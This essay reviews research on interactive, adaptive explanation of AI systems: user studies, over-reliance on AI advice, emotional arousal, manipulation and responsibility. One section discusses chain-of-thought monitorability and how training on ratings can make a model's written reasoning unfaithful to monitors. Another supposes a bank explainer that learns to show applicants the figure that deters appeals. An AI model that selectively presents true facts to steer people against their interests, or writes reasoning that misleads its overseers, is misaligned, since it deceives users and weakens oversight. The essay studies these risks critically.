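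This gives Rohlfing's Δ a rough working form, at least for one board game, since the system tracks which facts it still has to explain. It also shares the formula's weakness, because a user who misunderstands a rule but clicks the positive icon will raise its estimate of her understanding. The system can't yet ask her whether she has understood. Its goal is also fixed, so she can't decide halfway through to hear only about strategy. Reading the conversations, the researchers found cases in which the system had interpreted a question correctly but explained something else first because the user seemed to lack the background for the answer, and she had no way of knowing this.

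The preregistered study had 199 participants in three groups of about 66. The baseline group read each fact once, as a plain statement, and could not give feedback. The second group used a version that updated the knowledge graph but kept the four traits at preset values. The third group used the full system. Everyone then answered questions about the rules and situations in the game, which gave scores for general and deep understanding.

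The full system beat the baseline on general understanding (p = .028) and deep understanding (p = .036). The version that tracked only knowledge did not (p = .194 and .238), and the two adaptive versions did not differ significantly from each other. The article gives no standardised effect sizes, but its t-values and group sizes imply these approximate advantages over the baseline, in standard deviations:

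| Version | Average turns | General understanding | Deep understanding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 80 | – | – |
| Adapts to knowledge only | 147 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Full SNAPE-PM | 146 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The 2026 article's results don't establish its conclusion that the full system explains more effectively and efficiently than one that adapts only to knowledge. Only one of the two versions differed significantly from the baseline, but the gap between them is about 0.13 standard deviations, and a study would need more than 800 people per group to detect a gap that small reliably. Their explanations were also almost equally long, although the full system combined several facts in one turn slightly more often (6.47% of turns against 5.68%).

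The advantage over the baseline is better supported, but adaptation may not be the cause. Users of the adaptive versions had nearly twice as many turns, with examples and rephrasings that the baseline group did not get. A longer fixed explanation might also have helped. An earlier study of SNAPE, the system's predecessor, offers some support for adaptation. It compared two adaptive versions with a baseline, and only the version that kept adapting during the explanation significantly improved deep understanding.

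Users felt more in control with the adaptive versions but found the baseline more consistent. They also rated the full system as less structured and less relevant than the baseline. Satisfaction and perceived understanding did not differ significantly.

### Telling a language model to monitor its user

A general language model can hold a conversation about almost any topic without a hand-built knowledge graph. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025), Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues tested whether a prompt is enough to make such a model explain as Rohlfing recommends. They used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024. They tried two prompts. The plain prompt told the model to act as an explainer. The enhanced prompt also defined monitoring and scaffolding and told the model to use both without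 mentioning them.

Participants chatted with the model for up to 15 minutes about Quarto!, black holes or the human sleep cycle. Fichtel and colleagues kept 277 of the 300 who finished the study, removing those who had not talked about their topic. A test of 14 statements measured comprehension, and five multiple-choice questions measured enabledness.

| Measure | Plain prompt | Enhanced prompt | Significant difference |
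| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of conversation | 12 min 26 s | 13 min 25 s | yes |
| Messages from the user | 8.2 | 9.3 | yes |
| Sentences per reply from the model | 17.8 | 12.0 | yes |
| Co-construction, as rated by users (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 | yes |
| Comprehension | 75.1% | 74.6% | no |
| Enabledness | 67.0% | 69.5% | no |

The enhanced prompt produced livelier conversations but no clear gain in understanding. The reported averages and spreads give a 95% confidence interval for the difference in comprehension of about −4 to +3 percentage points. The full SNAPE-PM's advantage over its baseline would equal about 7 points here, so a benefit that large looks unlikely. For enabledness, the interval is −3 to +8, so a benefit is more plausible.

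The null result is more favorable to the enhanced prompt than it looks. Users of the enhanced prompt learned about as much as those with the plain prompt, although they received about a fifth less text over the whole conversation, a figure obtained by multiplying the averages. The plain prompt was also a strong baseline, because people using it could already ask whatever they liked.

To check whether the model monitored its users, Fichtel and colleagues automatically labelled each turn using a scheme from Wachsmuth and Alshomary's *Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand* (2022), which studied videos of experts explaining a topic to people ranging from a child to a colleague. With the enhanced prompt, the model tested prior knowledge and asked questions more often, and users explained more in their own words. The labels are rough, since the classifier scored 0.41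 for explanation moves, such as testing someone's understanding, and 0.48 for dialogue acts, such as asking a question, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

There is even less evidence on scaffolding. Fichtel and colleagues checked whether the model's language became simpler after a user signalled confusion, but users did so in only 14 of the conversations with the enhanced prompt. On a standard readability index, average complexity rose by 38% for Quarto! but fell by 15% for sleep and 14% for black holes. With so few cases, these averages could easily be due to chance, and simpler language is only one way to help a confused user.

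In some conversations, users steered the explanation themselves. One person who got a long answer about black holes from the plainly prompted model asked to take it "bit by bit". With the enhanced prompt, the model could make steering harder by repeatedly testing the user. When it asked a Quarto! learner to think up a strategic move, the learner replied, "I have another question, excuse me".

Newer models follow instructions much better than Llama 3.1, so its uneven scaffolding may be a poor guide to what a prompt can achieve now. Users rated the enhanced version as more attentive to them, but on average their test scores showed no better understanding, which is a reason for caution with any model. The SNAPE-PM researchers plan to compare it with an explainer based on a language model, but had not done so when they published their study.

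### Separating adaptation from engagement

Mindlin's experiment is the best evidence here that interaction itself can help people understand an AI model, because both groups had access to the same explanations. It supports letting people choose what to look at and when, but not monitoring or scaffolding, which the software didn't do.

Testing adaptation requires two groups of users who interact with the system equally and differ only in whether it uses what it learns about them. The two adaptive versions of SNAPE-PM come closest, with the same interface and almost the same number of turns. But both adapted to the user's knowledge, so comparing them can only show what the four traits add.

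A stricter experiment would give everyone the same feedback buttons and let the system respond to half the participants as usual. For each of the others, it would replay the choices it had made for an earlier participant. Both groups would click just as much and get the same number of examples and repetitions, but only the first would get them in response to its own feedback. The system would still have to answer everyone's typed questions, or people would notice it was ignoring them. If the first group understood more, the benefit would have to come from adaptation.

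## Whether interactive explanation can scale to complex AI systems

Most of the evidence for adaptive explanation comes from Quarto!, a game whose rules an explainer's designers can write down in full. Fichtel's team also studied explanations of black holes and sleep, topics covered in any encyclopedia. A large neural network is harder to explain because often nobody knows what caused a particular output, so nobody can give the explainer a list of true statements about it. TalkToModel and Mindlin's system explained real models, but these were small enough for software to rerun on demand, and neither system adapted to what its user had understood.

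### Where the content comes from

The formula in the 2021 framework takes the explainer's own conception of the explanandum for granted. Suppose the system tells the job seeker that it compared her with earlier clients, when its recommendation depended mostly on her postcode. It monitors her carefully and rephrases whatever confuses her, and after a few turns she can restate everything. Δ, the gap between the explainer's goal and its estimate of her understanding, has fallen to zero, but she is misinformed, and with better monitoring the system would only have misinformed her faster. This objection is an inference from the formula, but it applies to any explainer whose content might be false.

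Language models make such errors easy to miss because they explain their outputs so fluently. Many write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer, and a designer might be tempted to show users this text as the explanation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measures of whether a person can follow the text and whether it contains all the reasoning the answer needed. It treats faithfulness, or whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer, as a separate property that needs its own tests. A user can tell by reading whether the text is easy to follow, but text that is easy to follow may still be unfaithful.

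Chains of thought are still useful evidence. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring them for misbehaviour can work far better than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that rewarding a model for the reasoning it writes might make that reasoning less faithful. Even rewarding only the final answer for looking good could have this effect, because the same weights often produce the reasoning and the answer. OpenAI says researchers also worry about changes in training data and continued scaling.

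The warning about training seems especially relevant to interactive explanation, though this too is an inference. A company that trained an explainer on its users' ratings would reward explanations for looking good. In Mindlin's experiment, users' ratings were a poor guide to what helped people learn, so training on them could make an explainer's output less useful as well as less accurate.

A reasonable defense of Rohlfing's approach is that co-construction was never meant to replace technical XAI. Technical methods supply information about the system, and the dialogue establishes which of it the explainee needs. In *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance*, Kalo and Guha (2025) propose provenance, the record of which data and processing steps produced an output, as one source of this information. Their prototype chatbot explains a system that learns to describe a category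 from examples. For the category of Oscar-winning actors, these include Meryl Streep as a positive example and Keanu Reeves as a negative one. The chatbot adds the provenance records and the conversation so far to a language model's prompt, and the model writes the answer.

One of their sample conversations shows the promise and limits of this design. When a simulated user asks about an actor who won an Oscar for something other than acting, the chatbot correctly replies that the records don't cover this. But earlier, when the user asked about an actor who was nominated but never won, the chatbot said firmly that such a person would not belong to the category. It seems to have inferred this from the category's name and the listed examples. TalkToModel would have run the model on the new case. A record of how a system reached one result doesn't show what it would do with a different input.

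Kalo and Guha tested the chatbot with six types of simulated user, such as a "data skeptic" and a business strategist, on ten learned descriptions. A separate language-model agent graded the conversations from 1 to 5. Correctness and fidelity averaged about 4.8 across the six types, and engagement averaged 3.6. Fidelity meant staying true to the question and the supplied context, so a high score doesn't show that the chatbot described the learning system's inner workings correctly. No people took part. Kalo and Guha think tests with real users are not feasible for so many kinds of user and task, but nobody can tell whether the explanations help without at least some of these tests.

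A combined system would need records of the steps outside the network, experiments to test what happens inside it, and a dialogue to establish which the user's question requires. If the loan applicant asked whether the bank had used her old address, the software would check the record. If she asked whether her debts mattered, it would rerun the model with lower debts. If she asked why the network had learned to weigh debts so heavily, it might have to answer that nobody knows. A designer could make the software link each supported statement to its record or test and label the others as guesses. The dialogue would also help the software select one test from the thousands it could run, based on what the applicant asked.

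The parts exist in separate systems. Kalo and Guha's prototype uses records, TalkToModel runs experiments, and SNAPE-PM keeps a partner model. They would be easiest to combine for a model with a fixed set of inputs, like the bank's. Software can also change a large language model's input and check whether the output changes, but there are far more possible changes to try, and a change that alters the output shows that the changed part mattered without showing how.

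### Rebuilding the explainer for a new subject

The 2026 book by Rohlfing and colleagues has a chapter on the models of the situation, the explanandum and the partner that underlie an explanation. Judging by SNAPE-PM's design, some of the work of building these models carries over to new subjects. Its methods for updating estimates, choosing the next step and estimating cognitive load from typing speed don't depend on Quarto!, but the designers would have to replace the knowledge graph, the examples and the comparisons with chess. They would also need new evidence of expertise and a new test of understanding. This is manageable for a board game, whose rules stay the same, but someone would have to keep redoing it for an AI system that its developer updates every few months.

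Language models remove much of this effort. Fichtel's team needed no knowledge graph to cover three topics, and Kalo and Guha even used language models as their test users. Philipp Cimiano, who leads TRR 318 with Rohlfing, told Nienhaus that the release of ChatGPT was a "huge challenge" for the centre, which set up a working group in response. He objects that such models often ignore the specific situation and "don't really understand who is asking or why".

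He said this in 2025, and part of the problem is what information designers give the model. A current model with access to the job seeker's file and her earlier conversations would have much of the missing context. In *Interaction History in Social XAI*, Thommes, Främling and colleagues (2026) criticize much XAI research for looking at single encounters, as if people had no past or future with the system. They note that repeated interactions and second-hand knowledge strongly affect attitudes and behaviour. For example, a job seeker may deal with the same system for months and hear about it from others in the waiting room.

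Text chat also loses signals that people use face to face. A study summarized in TRR 318's *Erklärungen gemeinsam entwickeln* (2026) found that people explaining something to each other often look away as one topic closes and another begins, especially when both do so together. A chat program has to ask whether the user is ready to move on, or guess from what she types.

A camera would only partly solve the problem, because faces are easy to misread. In another project, TRR 318 researchers are filming people at two clinics while they listen to the rules of board games. Early results suggest that people under stress sometimes show understanding differently. Clark and Krych's builders showed what they had understood by how they moved the blocks. A loan applicant only reads the explanation, so a text-based explainer would probably have to ask her to apply what she has learned.

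### Over-reliance

An explainer that converses well may also make people too willing to accept the AI system's recommendations. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, had 306 people judge ten loan applications. Participants first decided on each application on their own, then saw an AI model's recommendation and could change their decision. The model was right 70% of the time.

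One group saw only the verdict. The other four could also explore the same five kinds of explanation, including feature attributions and counterfactuals. One of these groups used a tabbed dashboard, one a scripted chat with buttons, one an "evaluative" version of that chat, and one a free chat with GPT-4, which chose and worded the explanations.

| Group | Switched to the model's correct verdict | Kept a correct decision against the model | Final accuracy | Average time |
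| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict only | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Evaluative chat | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chat | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

The second column of percentages measures resistance to over-reliance (accepting an AI system's advice when it is wrong). All four groups with explanations resisted significantly less than the group without them. The dashboard alone halved the resistance rate, and the scripted chat was not significantly worse than the dashboard, so conversation itself was not the main cause of the drop. The GPT-4 chat, however, was significantly worse than the dashboard.

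People with explanations also accepted more of the model's correct verdicts, although only the scripted chat differed significantly from the verdict alone, and the overall test missed the study's stricter threshold (p = .026 against .0125). The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. Every group did worse on average than a person would have done by accepting every verdict. The GPT-4 chat took about four minutes longer per application than the verdict alone, so language models may save designers time but take up more of users' time.

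According to the abstract, conversation improved understanding, but the hypothesis test showed no significant difference between the dashboard and the scripted chats. On an objective measure, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other three groups that received explanations. This measure compared the three features a participant named as most important with the model's ranking, based on Shapley values. The measure is imperfect because participants named the features behind their own decision, so someone who understood the model but disagreed with it would also score badly.

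He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. The size of the effect is uncertain. The model was right 70% of the time, so each person saw only about three wrong verdicts, and the researchers added the GPT-4 group after preregistering the study. GPT-4 is also now an old model.

More importantly for Rohlfing, none of these interfaces kept an estimate of what the user had understood. A system that tested its users might plausibly break the illusion by showing them what they had missed. The SNAPE-PM experiment can't support this idea, because its participants were learning a game and had no AI advice to accept or reject.

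Miller has proposed a different remedy called evaluative AI, in which the system offers evidence for and against the decision a person is considering. A loan officer inclined to lend might see that the applicant's credit history supports the loan but her income counts against it. Miller and his colleagues based their evaluative chat on this idea. The chat encouraged participants to check the three features they had named in their first decision against the explanations.

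The evaluative chat did not significantly improve trust or reliance compared with the ordinary scripted chat. But it was a weak test of Miller's proposal, because participants also saw the model's verdict and got feedback on how their criteria differed from the model's. Seeing this information may have drawn them towards the model's verdict as much as it helped them test their own judgement.

The user's emotional state may also matter. Paderborn University's *Between excitement and composure* describes a 2026 TRR 318 study by Kirsten Thommes, Olesja Lammert and Maurice Pape. They asked 73 people to imagine situations meant to evoke different emotional states, then gave some a solvable task and others an unsolvable one, and measured their heart rates. Participants with high or low arousal followed AI recommendations more often than those with moderate arousal.

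Pape interprets this as a sign that moderately aroused people examine advice more critically. That is possible, but following advice is over-reliance only when the advice is wrong, and 73 people is a small sample for establishing a U-shaped pattern. An earlier experiment, summarized in *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* (2025), suggests that the explanation matters too. Highly aroused participants were more likely to follow advice that came with an explanation, while those with low arousal preferred advice without one.

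The same TRR 318 project is now developing an explainer that takes arousal into account. According to Paderborn University's *TRR 318-2*, both the user and the system should be able to intervene when arousal might distort a decision. It isn't clear yet which interventions would work. *Emotion-sensitive Explanation Model* (2025) cites a study in which nudging changed people's emotions but had no significant effect on their decisions. Simple warnings may not be enough either. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, also of TRR 318, studied whether encouraging distrust helps people deal with AI errors. Paderborn University's *AI study shows* summarizes the result: warnings often don't have the intended effect.

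### Manipulation

Software that can detect when a user is agitated or inattentive could use that information to help her or to get her to agree. Alpsancar and Klenk discuss both possibilities in *The Risk of Manipulation and Deception in sXAI*, a chapter of the 2026 book. They think skilful users can use an adaptive system to get an explanation relevant to them, but this demands a lot of skill, which conflicts with the promise that AI saves effort. They also warn that dialogue with a humanlike system can make it seem trustworthy whether or not its explanations are good. The results for the GPT-4 chat are consistent with this, though He and colleagues did not vary how humanlike the system seemed.

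People can manipulate others without saying anything false. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, uses what he calls the indifference view to explain why even revealing the factors behind an algorithm's output can be manipulative. On this view, manipulators want their influence to work but don't care whether it shows people good reasons.

In the bank's loan model, for example, income lowered the applicant's score by 15 or 20 points, depending on the order of the calculation, and both figures are correct. Suppose applicants like her appeal less often when they hear that income was the main problem, and the bank's explainer learned to show them the higher figure. The bank would then be using a correct figure to prevent an appeal rather than to inform her. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, by Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, identifies this as a general risk wherever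 several explanations fit the same decision.

Adaptation would make such a policy harder to detect, because each applicant could get a different version. An auditor would have to compare many conversations and the partner models behind them. Until someone does, the applicant has grounds for caution. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Healthy distrust in AI systems* that distrust of even a well-built system can be justified when there is good reason to believe that others are using it against a person's interests.

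Some outside critics make related arguments. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, say that XAI research, including the human-centred kind that draws on social science, provides ideal conditions for deceptive explanations, and they demonstrate the problem in a user study. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, adds that explanations can deceive unintentionally because of technical limitations, human biases and organisational priorities. These are criticisms of XAI in general or of its human-centred branch. They apply to Rohlfing's co-construction only as far as an adaptive explainer chooses what to say based on how people react.

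### Responsibility

If explainer and explainee build an explanation together, it is less clear who is responsible when it leads to a bad decision. In *Responsibilities in sXAI*, Rohlfing, Alpsancar and Schulte (2026) expect people to treat increasingly adaptive systems as partners that have roles in the dialogue and responsibility for fulfilling them. They also expect people to react to these systems much as they do to other people, for instance with resentment when one lets them down.

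They call the software a marginal agent rather than a full moral agent because its grasp of norms is limited, and they suggest that its partners can scaffold it, which reverses the usual direction of help. They borrow three concepts from the philosopher David Shoemaker to organise responsibility for decisions. Attributability concerns whether an action reflects someone's character, answerability whether they can give reasons for their judgment, and accountability whether others can blame them for how they treated people.

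In the loan case, the explainer could be answerable in a limited way, by giving the applicant reasons and responding when she questions them. But it can't compensate her for a wrong refusal, so the bank would have to remain accountable. Fritz, Brandt and colleagues would reject even this limited answerability, since they argue that the terms "moral agent" and "agency" should be reserved for humans.

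*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) warns that when a system explains its decisions afterwards, people may start to see the system itself as blameworthy. They may also wrongly think that those affected by its decisions have meaningful control over it. A system that discusses its reasons at length could strengthen both impressions. The applicant might spend an hour questioning the bank's explainer and seem to have had a say in the outcome, even if the software had no power to change the refusal. She would also need to know who at the bank could change it.
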